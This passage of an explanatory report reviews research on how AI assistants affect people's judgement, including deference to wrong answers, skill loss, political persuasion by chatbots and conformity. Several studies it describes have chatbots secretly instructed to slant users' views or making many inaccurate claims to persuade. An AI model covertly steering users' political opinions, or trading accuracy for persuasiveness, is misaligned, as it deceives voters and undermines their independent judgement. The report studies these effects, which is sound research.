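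In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per problem. On a problem without the assistant, the time limit cut accuracy from 47 to 33 per cent. Participants under the time limit who used the assistant at least twice got 71 per cent right when it was right and 12 per cent when it was wrong. A good assistant can evidently offset the effect of time pressure, but people chose how often to use it, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between those who used it more and those who used it less.

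In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and immediately learned whether they were right.

| Experiment | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

With financial rewards and feedback, people rejected 42 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent without them. But the rewards and feedback helped people even more when they had no assistant, so a wrong assistant lowered their performance by 19 points, up from 12. Because participants got the rewards and feedback together, the experiment can't show which of them made people more careful.

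Shaw and Nave then pooled the data from 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. When people consulted the assistant and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 73 per cent of the time, overrode it and answered correctly 20 per cent of the time, and overrode it but still answered incorrectly 7 per cent of the time. People who trusted AI less were better at resisting wrong answers, as were those who enjoyed thinking hard or scored well on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), but trust made the biggest difference.

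Shaw and Nave count every adopted wrong answer as surrender and every successful override as offloading. This measure is rough because they could not observe what people were thinking. Someone who carefully studied the assistant's explanation for a wrong answer and found it convincing still counts as having surrendered.

### How accurate an assistant has to be

Whether surrender does harm overall depends on how often the assistant is right. Suppose access raises accuracy by 25 points when the assistant is right and lowers it by 15 when it is wrong, and write p for the share of its answers that are right. The average change in accuracy is then

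25 × p − 15 × (1 − p) = 40p − 15

The gain is positive when the assistant is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time, and it reaches 23 points at 95 per cent. At 50 per cent, roughly the rate in the experiments, it is 5 points, so people did better on average with an assistant that was wrong about half the time than with no assistant. But their confidence rose by about 12 points, so they also became more overconfident.

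The gain from using an assistant depends on how well people do without it. In the first experiment, people working alone got more than half of the answers wrong, which left much room to improve. Someone who would be right 90 per cent of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points. A person who adopts every answer is as accurate as the assistant, so access helps them only if the assistant is more accurate than they would be alone.

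The formula also assumes that people catch the same share of errors even when errors are rare. In practice, they may stop looking for them. If nobody caught any, each wrong answer would cause a loss of about 46 points instead of 15, but at 95 per cent accuracy the average gain would fall only from 23 points to about 21.

So the average barely reflects the errors that nobody catches, and some of those errors matter far more than others. If a chatbot gives a voter the wrong registration deadline, they may be unable to vote, no matter how many other questions it answered correctly.

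### Questions with no answer key

Many political questions have no value of p to put into the formula. Whether a state should borrow for water projects depends partly on facts, which a chatbot can get right or wrong. It also depends on how much the voter cares about future residents compared with today's taxpayers, and there is no correct answer to that.

People do follow AI advice on moral questions. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 people judged moral dilemmas after seeing answers that went against widely accepted moral norms. These came from a majority of other people, an AI that answered briefly, or an AI that also gave reasons. The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which most people said they agreed with ChatGPT's advice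 to sacrifice one life to save five, and people lied more for money after reading AI advice that promoted dishonesty.

Some of this may be ordinary persuasion. A person who changes their mind after reading a good reason for sacrificing one life is still thinking. Invented dilemmas also tend to be unfamiliar, so people probably hold weaker views on them than on abortion or immigration. Still, the experiments don't support the idea that people ask machines only about facts and decide moral questions themselves.

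### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

A voter who knows nothing about a race can leave that line of the ballot blank. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI makes people less willing to decline to answer when they don't know. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, which got nearly all of these questions wrong.

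In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for those who could consult it. In a repeat, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. Across the later experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI got 28 per cent of the answers right and those with it got 9 per cent. Some people must therefore have given up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. Yet people with AI had an average confidence of 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without it.

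Small stakes helped only a little. When participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder on every question, those with AI declined to answer 8 per cent of the time instead of 2. They also asked for advice less often and got 16 per cent right instead of 11. Results were similar when the advice appeared unrequested, as AI summaries now do in search engines.

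Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the AI was nearly always wrong, but participants had no way of knowing that. The researchers also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. People used to such models had some reason to expect a right answer. The experiments show that people stop saying "I don't know" once an answer is available. It remains untested whether this happens as much when the AI is usually right, in which case answering more often might be an improvement.

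Developers could instead design the AI to abstain when it lacks a reliable answer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how 455 participants responded to this while making eight personal finance decisions. One group got advice every time. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two of the decisions.

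On the last two decisions, everyone got advice again. People who rated themselves as financially skilled accepted it 53 per cent of the time if the AI had sometimes withheld advice, and 38 per cent if it had not. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73 to 68 per cent, which could be due to chance. Those who rated themselves as skilled apparently found it tiring to weigh up a recommendation on every decision.

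All the advice in this experiment was good, so accepting more of it was an improvement. If the AI still made mistakes when it did answer, the same experts might also accept more bad advice. The people most likely to accept an answer without checking it, those who doubted their own knowledge, hardly changed their behavior.

### When deferring is sensible

Most of what people know comes from sources they have never checked. Patients take the pills their doctor prescribes, and readers trust the dates in an encyclopedia. If a chatbot knows more than its user, deferring to it seems just as sensible, and Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be the best choice in some fields. Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* gives the examples of engineers, forecasters and insurers, who predict better from records of past cases than from hunches. The essay notes that some people would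 extend this to morality and let a less biased system decide what is right.

The usual reply is that deference is sensible only if people can tell when a source has become unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether they can. Students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for a particular answer, true or false. Depending on the condition, the adviser was right on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

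In one experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation with an adviser. On the fifth question, 95 per cent of them switched to the adviser's answer if its previous four had all been right, compared with 61 per cent if all four had been wrong. In a second experiment, students got no feedback, and the figures were almost the same, at 90 and 89 per cent.

In a third experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was one that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

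| Adviser's record | Persuaded, with feedback | Persuaded, no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Feedback protected students from the bad adviser, but it also made them more likely to be misled by the good one. Two-thirds of those who had seen the good adviser get four answers right then gave up a correct answer they had been sure of when it disagreed, which shows how people can miss a rare error from a reliable source.

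Students without feedback rated the always-wrong adviser as wrong more often than they did the always-right one, but relied on it just as much. Their own knowledge gave them some protection. On the first question, which they had answered confidently, the adviser persuaded 84 per cent of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong. Ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to give false answers, so these figures are probably higher than they would be in everyday use.

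Voters rarely get the kind of feedback that helped these students. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on a ballot measure may wait years to learn what the measure did, and may never find out what would have happened without it.

Patients can't check most diagnoses, but their trust is reasonable largely because other people check doctors' work through medical exams, licences and lawsuits. Editors do the same for reference books. Similarly, users don't have to catch a chatbot's errors themselves, as long as someone competent does and the users hear about it. Independent testing could catch errors in facts about elections, but it can't settle what a voter should value, because there is nothing to test those answers against.

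### Whether people lose the skill

People who let a chatbot do their reading or reasoning might lose the ability to do it themselves. Relying on a doctor doesn't carry this risk, because patients never practised medicine.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a short-term version of this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, some people could use GPT-5 for 12 fraction problems before the researchers removed it without warning. This group then solved 57 per cent of the next three problems, compared with 74 per cent among people who had never had GPT-5, and skipped more of them.

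Liu and colleagues' first experiment was flawed because it excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak students could pass that test by copying from the AI. The second experiment tested everyone's ability beforehand. The gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers went on to solve 65 per cent of the problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the hints may not explain the difference.

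Participants took these tests minutes after the help ended, and their pay did not depend on getting the answers right. Some may have lost interest rather than ability.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, using data from an online mathematics platform. It compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they can't easily paste. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to graph problems. In supervised tests, the odds of getting word problems right fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems, which would lower a 60 per cent success rate to about 53 per cent.

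The researchers could not see who used AI, and the fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent. But the odds rose in unsupervised tests, as one would expect if students were using chatbots, and that rise is hard to explain otherwise.

The study closest to politics is *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), in which 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake over a month. They did 21 per cent better with an AI's help, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15 per cent. Trattner (2026) points out in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* that the study had no comparison group without AI, so accuracy may have fallen because the later items were harder or the participants were bored.

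Trattner's review of this research is cautious. In one study, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4 per cent afterwards, but other things may have changed at the same time. An experiment on a decision-making task found no loss of skill after the AI's help ended. Nobody has yet shown that using a chatbot makes voters permanently worse at judging politics, and the BallotBot quiz showed no sign of it.

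Two surveys often cited in this debate are weaker evidence. Michael Gerlich (2025) found that people who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking, but people who dislike thinking hard may use AI more. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) found that office workers who trusted AI more reported putting less critical effort into tasks they did with it, but this doesn't show that they lost the ability to do those tasks.

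### Getting people to check

Most attempts to reduce unchecked reliance on AI make people trust all its advice less, when the aim is for them to reject only the bad advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from pictures. The experiment tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but people generally got no better at telling good advice from bad. In some conditions, they became more confident after relying on the AI badly.

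*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments, with 3,208 participants in total, in which brief warnings about AI cut its effect on people's attitudes and beliefs by 48 per cent. This is an improvement only if the warnings work better against misleading arguments than against accurate ones, because a voter who ignores a chatbot's correct account of a ballot measure is no better off.

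*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that an AI's explanations alone don't reduce overreliance and can increase it, because they make the AI seem more trustworthy. According to research summarised in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations help if they make checking an answer easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A link to the relevant paragraph of the official voter guide would meet that condition, but several more paragraphs of fluent argument would not.

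Another approach, which Trattner proposes testing, is to show users the evidence and ask for their own judgement before revealing the AI's verdict. He also cites an experiment in which people trusted a misleading assistant less when its interface gave them ways to verify its claims, whether using them was required or optional.

A voter can do something similar without a special interface by reading the measure's summary and forming a tentative view before opening the chatbot.

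## How chatbots change political opinions

A voter who already has a view may change it after talking to a chatbot. If the chatbot gave good reasons, the voter has learned something. But a voter who just assumed that an answer with so many facts must be right has replaced one mental shortcut with another.

### Two routes to persuasion

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, separates these two possibilities. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments in a message. People with the motivation and ability to do this take the central route, where only strong arguments persuade them. People who are distracted or don't much care about the subject take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the speaker's apparent authority. Most persuasion probably involves both routes.

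Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested the idea in 1981 with a proposal to make university students pass a final exam before graduating. They told some students that the exam might begin the following year, and others that it might be ten years away. Those who might have to take it responded mainly to the quality of the arguments. The others cared more about whether the proposal came from a commission led by a Princeton professor or from a class at a local high school.

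The model also predicts that opinions formed by the central route last longer. How long a chatbot's influence lasts is therefore a clue to how that influence works, but a better test is whether people respond differently to good and bad arguments.

### Conversations before three elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiments on chatbots and voting. In the first, 2,306 Americans discussed the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot a few months before the vote. Participants first picked the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained in their own words how Kamala Harris and Donald Trump compared on it. The chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o with access to web search, received these answers and argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random. The conversation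 had three rounds and took about six minutes.

Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved a little over two points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* The chatbots also made their own candidate's supporters two to three points more likely to say they would vote. Their instructions to talk the other side's supporters out of voting had no clear effect.

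Lin and colleagues found larger effects before the 2025 elections in Canada, with 1,530 participants, and Poland, with 2,118. They used versions of GPT and DeepSeek in both countries, and also Llama in Canada. Canadians who talked to a chatbot supporting the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, ended up 10 points closer to him than those whose chatbot supported the Liberal, Mark Carney. The gap was about the same in Poland, but only 2.9 points in the United States. Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides, so the effect of a single chatbot was smaller. Americans may have been harder to persuade because they already knew so much about Trump and Harris.

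A smaller experiment, on a Massachusetts measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, is the most relevant to long ballots. Among 193 people without strong views, those who talked to a chatbot in favour of the measure were 23 points more supportive afterwards than those who talked to one against it. Strong opponents moved by 15 points and strong supporters by 6, compared with a control group whose chatbot argued that cats are better than dogs. Participants' opinions on legalising cannabis, a more familiar question, hardly changed.

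How long the effects last is less certain. Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later, and 84 per cent responded. They estimate that slightly more than a third of the initial change remained. But this estimate comes from comparing people whose views changed a lot with people whose views changed little, and those groups may have differed in other ways. In a direct comparison of people randomly assigned to the two chatbots, the remaining effect on candidate preference was about a quarter of the original and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lin and colleagues reply that this comparison had too little statistical power to detect such a small effect.

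Some of the chatbots' claims were also inaccurate. An AI model with web access scored the accuracy of their statements from 0 to 100, and the pro-Trump chatbot averaged about 22 points lower than the pro-Harris one. A panel of 801 Democrats and Republicans generally agreed with the model's scores on a sample of 80 statements, so the scoring model's bias probably doesn't fully explain the difference. In Canada and Poland, chatbots supporting the candidate on the right were also less accurate, but only by about 3 and 6 points. The scores partly measure one-sidedness as well as falsehood. For example, a passage praising Harris for her transparency scored zero largely because it was subjective and "heavily biased".

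### The effect of more facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* on the same day, reports a much larger set of experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The models ranged from small downloadable ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers then used AI, checked against professional fact-checkers, to assess 466,769 of the models' claims.

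Each model followed one of eight persuasion strategies. Models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points on average, compared with 10.6 points for models instructed to give facts and evidence. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than the basic instruction. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

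Personalization made little difference. Some models received a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and others were trained on data that included people's age, gender and party. Together these methods added less than half a point. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

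The more persuasive versions were often less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. In Smithsonian magazine, David Rand, who worked on both sets of experiments, suggested that a chatbot that needs many facts will "run out of good ones" and start using worse ones.

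Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training:

| | Average chatbot | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Change among people who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

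The most persuasive chatbot would therefore make six or seven inaccurate claims in a conversation, compared with about one from an average chatbot. It would also make about three times as many accurate claims as the average chatbot.

### Good reasons or a lot of reasons

People seemed to respond to evidence more than to emotional technique or personal targeting, as we would expect if they were processing the messages by the central route. When Lin and colleagues told some of the chatbots not to use facts, the gap between the two sides' chatbots fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. When they told some of the Polish chatbots not to personalize their messages, the gap fell only to 8.4, a drop that could be due to chance.

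But the chatbots without facts were also told not to use reasoning of any kind, which left them with little but metaphor. One compared Carney to a seasoned ship's captain and then to a skilled gardener. Comparing the chatbots with and without facts shows that people want more than metaphors, but it can't show whether they judged the facts carefully or were just impressed to hear some.

People can treat the number of arguments as a cue. In 1984 Petty and Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments, some strong and some weak. When the issue would not affect them, students were persuaded more by nine arguments than by three, even if the arguments were weak. When it would affect them, adding arguments helped only if they were strong. Conversations in Hackenburg's experiments averaged nine minutes, so a chatbot making 25 claims would make one about every 20 seconds, too fast for most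 people to check.

When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up facts, it became slightly less accurate, but its persuasiveness did not change significantly. Across all their experiments, inaccurate claims were no more or less persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims. This suggests that participants could not tell which claims were false, or did not try to.

People persuaded by a chatbot's false claims may still have taken the central route rather than the peripheral one, because people can think hard about false information. If a chatbot invents a trial in which a policy halved crime, a careful listener who believes it has a strong reason to support the policy. To separate the two routes, researchers would need to vary the strength and number of a chatbot's arguments independently, as Petty and Cacioppo did with arguments on paper.

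Some evidence suggests that cues played a part. The American participants in Lin's experiment read beforehand that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental", although it had instructions to favour one candidate. Nature Asia (2025) reported that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, but the published procedure mentions this only in the debriefing. In Canada, an exploratory analysis found that people who trusted AI more also changed their minds more. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning that a chatbot favours the other party makes it less persuasive, even when its instructions stay the same.

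Another way to encourage the central route is to make people engage with the arguments. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested this and found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues found the same for tailoring, but their conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message. Their experiments were far larger. A conversation also gives a chatbot room for more claims, so its advantage may come more from the additional information than from the exchange.

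The most plausible reading is that people followed the arguments but accepted the factual claims without checking them. That takes more thought than obeying an authority, but it leaves voters vulnerable to false claims that are stated confidently. This reading would also explain how a persuasive adviser could talk students out of correct answers in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

### Changing minds about conspiracy theories

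The same method can correct false beliefs. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then spent three rounds answering that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found almost all of them true. Later research has repeated the result, with an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread.)

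The AI's reputation does not seem essential to persuasion. Esther Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations also reduced conspiracy beliefs when people thought they were talking to a person. This supports the central-route explanation, because a person arguing online lacks the special authority that people might grant a machine.

But chatbots can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In experiments reported in 2026, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. A version without its usual safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version gave similar results. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, so the protection came from limiting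 what the chatbot could claim rather than from participants' ability to recognise false claims.

### When the chatbot hides its slant

A chatbot can also influence people without openly arguing with them. Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) recruited about 300 Democrats and Republicans and gave them a version of ChatGPT that was neutral or had hidden instructions to lean liberal or conservative. In one task, participants gave their opinions on obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than a standard marriage. In another, they acted as mayor and divided a city's spare budget among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They could ask the chatbot whatever they liked before deciding the final split.

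Participants moved towards the chatbot's side in both tasks, even when it leaned against their own party. People who said they knew more about AI moved somewhat less. The experiment used unfamiliar subjects and an invented city, so participants could rely less on party loyalty than voters can in a real election. But many local ballot questions are just as unfamiliar.

A chatbot's writing can also be slanted without anyone asking for it. In an experiment published in *PNAS Nexus*, 1,912 people read accounts of historical events, such as the Seattle general strike of 1919. Those who read summaries that GPT-4o wrote without political instructions expressed more liberal opinions afterwards than those who read Wikipedia's account. This shows that the choice of source can shift opinions even when readers only want to know what happened. It does not show which account was fairer, since Wikipedia's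 has its own framing.

These readers had little reason to be on guard, because a history summary doesn't look like an attempt to persuade. They also couldn't tell which details it had left out. Trusting a source because it seems neutral is a shortcut, but it is hard to avoid when reading about an event for the first time.

### Persuasion in everyday use

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They used DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 to build an assistant that could search the web and write code, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

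For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups had the normal assistant. At the end, each person in one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

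| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support, if it were a ballot measure | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The estimate of 1 percentage point is too uncertain to rule out no effect. The result was weak partly because basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the assistant mention it, so the researchers added suggested questions and an economics story to everyone's home page. Even then, 40 per cent never saw a mention. Velez and colleagues had picked basic income because it fits into conversations about jobs and money. Abortion came up in only 0.04 per cent of conversations, so an assistant would have had far fewer chances to raise it.

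Rarity only partly explains the small effect. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who saw the assistant argue its side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the average effect on them would be 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. They had less effect than we would expect if hearing a view from a trusted assistant were enough to adopt it, which supports the idea that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information.

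Users of the secretly persuasive assistant were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably change more opinions but would also risk losing more users.

Hidden persuasion worked better when people were already discussing the subject. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to talk to the assistant about social media. They instructed the assistant to present social media favourably to some participants, whose attitudes became more favourable by 0.17 standard deviations. More than half of that effect remained three weeks later. Fisher's participants were also asking about the decision they had to make, as a voter does when asking a chatbot about a ballot measure. Velez's main result is therefore more reassuring about everyday conversations than about requests for voting advice.

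The field experiment has other limits. It covered one issue, the participants knew they were in a study, and the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions. A company could also train a model to be persuasive, and in some of Hackenburg's tests such training had a larger effect than better instructions. But payments and prompts probably gave the assistant more chances to persuade than it would normally get, and opinions on a bitterly fought election would be harder to change.

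Other research from 2026 confirms that chatbots are persuasive once a conversation starts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extends the evidence from opinions to behaviour. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested four leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4, on changing opinions about immigration and the minimum wage. Velez and colleagues cite this research as showing that Claude Sonnet models tend to be more persuasive than their rivals.

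A campaign has to get voters to talk to its chatbot, while advertisements reach people who never asked for them. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, well below the effects of chatbots in these experiments. But an advertisement can change more votes if it reaches enough people. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters. If 2 per cent of them talk to a chatbot and it changes the votes of 3 per cent of that group, it changes 60 votes. If 80 per cent see an advertisement and it changes the vote of one in every 500 people who see it, it changes 160.

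Participants in Hackenburg's experiments could stop after two turns without losing pay, yet conversations averaged seven. So people may enjoy discussing politics with a chatbot once they begin. Campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with voters, but those voters can ignore the messages and will also hear from the other side.

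## Conforming to a majority, human or artificial

A voter can also change position just from learning that most people disagree, without hearing any argument. Psychologists distinguish two main motives for conforming. In informational influence, people conform because others may know better. A newcomer who finds that all her neighbours oppose a dam might reasonably suppose that they know something about the river. In normative influence, people conform because disagreement can bring disapproval. The newcomer might think the dam is a good idea but keep quiet about it at a barbecue.

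The difference matters in elections because the ballot is secret. The newcomer will vote against the dam if she has come to believe her neighbours, but if she only wants to get on with them, she can agree with them at the barbecue and still vote for it.

### Asch's line experiments

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether a group could make people deny what they saw. He showed a group of men a line and asked each in turn which of three other lines was the same length. Only one of the men was a real participant, and he answered near the end. The other six to eight were confederates, people secretly working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer.

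In Asch's line-judging experiments, people who judged alone almost never made a mistake. Franzen and Mader (2023) report in *The power of social influence* that when the group gave a wrong answer, Asch's 123 participants also answered wrongly 36.8 per cent of the time. About a quarter of the participants never went along with the group.

Asch also varied the group. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) notes that the pressure to conform reached full strength with only three confederates. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), errors fell from about 32 per cent in Asch's first study to about 5.5 per cent when a single ally gave the right answer. The same paper describes a 1990 version in which public conformity was 58 per cent when the confederates seemed to belong to the participant's own group and 8 per cent when they seemed to be outsiders.

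Most of the men who conformed in Asch's experiments admitted that they had knowingly adopted the group's answer, as Sarközi, Jütersonke and colleagues (2022) recount in *The effects of social feedback on private opinions*. Some had decided that their own eyes were at fault, while others feared what the group would think of them.

### From lines to political opinions

Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in 2021 with 210 people recruited on the campus of the University of Bern, each of whom sat with five confederates. On the six rounds in which the confederates were wrong, participants gave the wrong answer 33 per cent of the time, with rates ranging from 10 to 47 per cent across rounds. That is close to Asch's result and somewhat above the average of 25 per cent in an earlier review of 44 replications.

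Half of the participants could earn an extra Swiss franc for each correct answer, and their error rate was 25 per cent. Earlier experiments with payment had produced conflicting results, perhaps because money affects the two motives for conforming differently. In one that Franzen and Mader describe, a reward for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. People who want the money have a reason to ignore the group when they can see the answer themselves, but to rely on the group more when they can't.

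The participants then answered five political questions aloud. The confederates said yes to the first and no to the other four, or the reverse.

| Should they have more power or freedom? | "Yes" when the group said yes | "Yes" when the group said no |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 27% | 3% |
| Trade unions | 72% | 29% |
| Employers' association | 44% | 6% |
| Citizens | 81% | 33% |
| Companies | 46% | 8% |

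The average gap was 38 percentage points, which Franzen and Mader treat as the rate of political conformity. This gap is between the effects of two groups pressing for opposite answers, so the effect of one group, compared with answering alone, was probably smaller. The questions were also mild and general, and many students may never have thought about how much power the employers' association should have.

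Richard Crutchfield had found similar effects in the 1950s with a more provocative question. Of 40 people who answered alone, 19 per cent agreed that a society may suspend free speech whenever it feels threatened, compared with 58 per cent of 50 people who thought the rest of their group agreed. The same pressure raised the share who named "subversive activities" as the country's most important problem from 12 to 48 per cent. Crutchfield's participants answered anonymously, so fear of disapproval is less likely to explain their answers than those of Asch's participants.

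In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, Mallinson and Hatemi (2018) chose a subject their participants cared about. Pennsylvania State University had fired its revered football coach, Joe Paterno, after the arrest of a former assistant for sexually abusing children, and students disagreed bitterly about whether the firing was right. The researchers put each of 34 students into a 30- to 45-minute discussion where everyone else opposed the student's view. Another 24 students only read information that contradicted their views.

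Mallinson and Hatemi asked for the students' private opinions before and after the experiment. They attribute changes of opinion in the discussion group to information that came from other people (33 per cent of the group), social pressure alone (10 per cent) and information alone (10 per cent). In Franzen and Mader's summary of the experiment, however, 38 per cent of the discussion group and 8 per cent of the readers changed their opinions. On either count, the main result depends on about a dozen students. It still suggests that people can give up a view they hold strongly, and that a fact may have more effect when they hear it from someone in person.

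### Public agreement and private belief

Franzen and Mader recorded only the answers people gave in front of the group, which can be misleading. In the experiment on moral dilemmas in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, some participants joined a video call with six confederates, answered aloud after hearing most of the others, and then answered again privately on a form. Among these participants, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones.

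Other participants heard a single "AI" voice, which was actually recordings that the researchers had scripted. Their spoken and written answers differed only 0.8 per cent of the time when the voice gave answers alone and 2.6 per cent when it also gave reasons. So although the voice with reasons was about as influential as the six people, it may have affected participants' beliefs very differently. One participant who heard answers alone saw no social risk in disagreeing: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

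Social influence can also change private opinions without any threat. Sarközi and colleagues asked people, alone at a computer, how far they agreed that killing and eating animals is part of human nature. Each person then read two made-up comments on their answer, presented as coming from anonymous group members. The comments still affected people's private opinions in an online survey up to two weeks later. But the strongest effect came from pairing a supportive comment with a critical one, which the researchers had expected to cancel out. Opinions also fluctuated a lot overall, so the experiment is better evidence that strangers' reactions influence opinions than of how they do so.

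People who agree with a majority only in public can still affect others. In the 1970s the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued that people who think they are in the minority tend to keep quiet, which makes their side look smaller and leads more of them to keep quiet. If several neighbours at the barbecue want the dam but don't say so, each may go home thinking that nobody else does.

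### Information cascades

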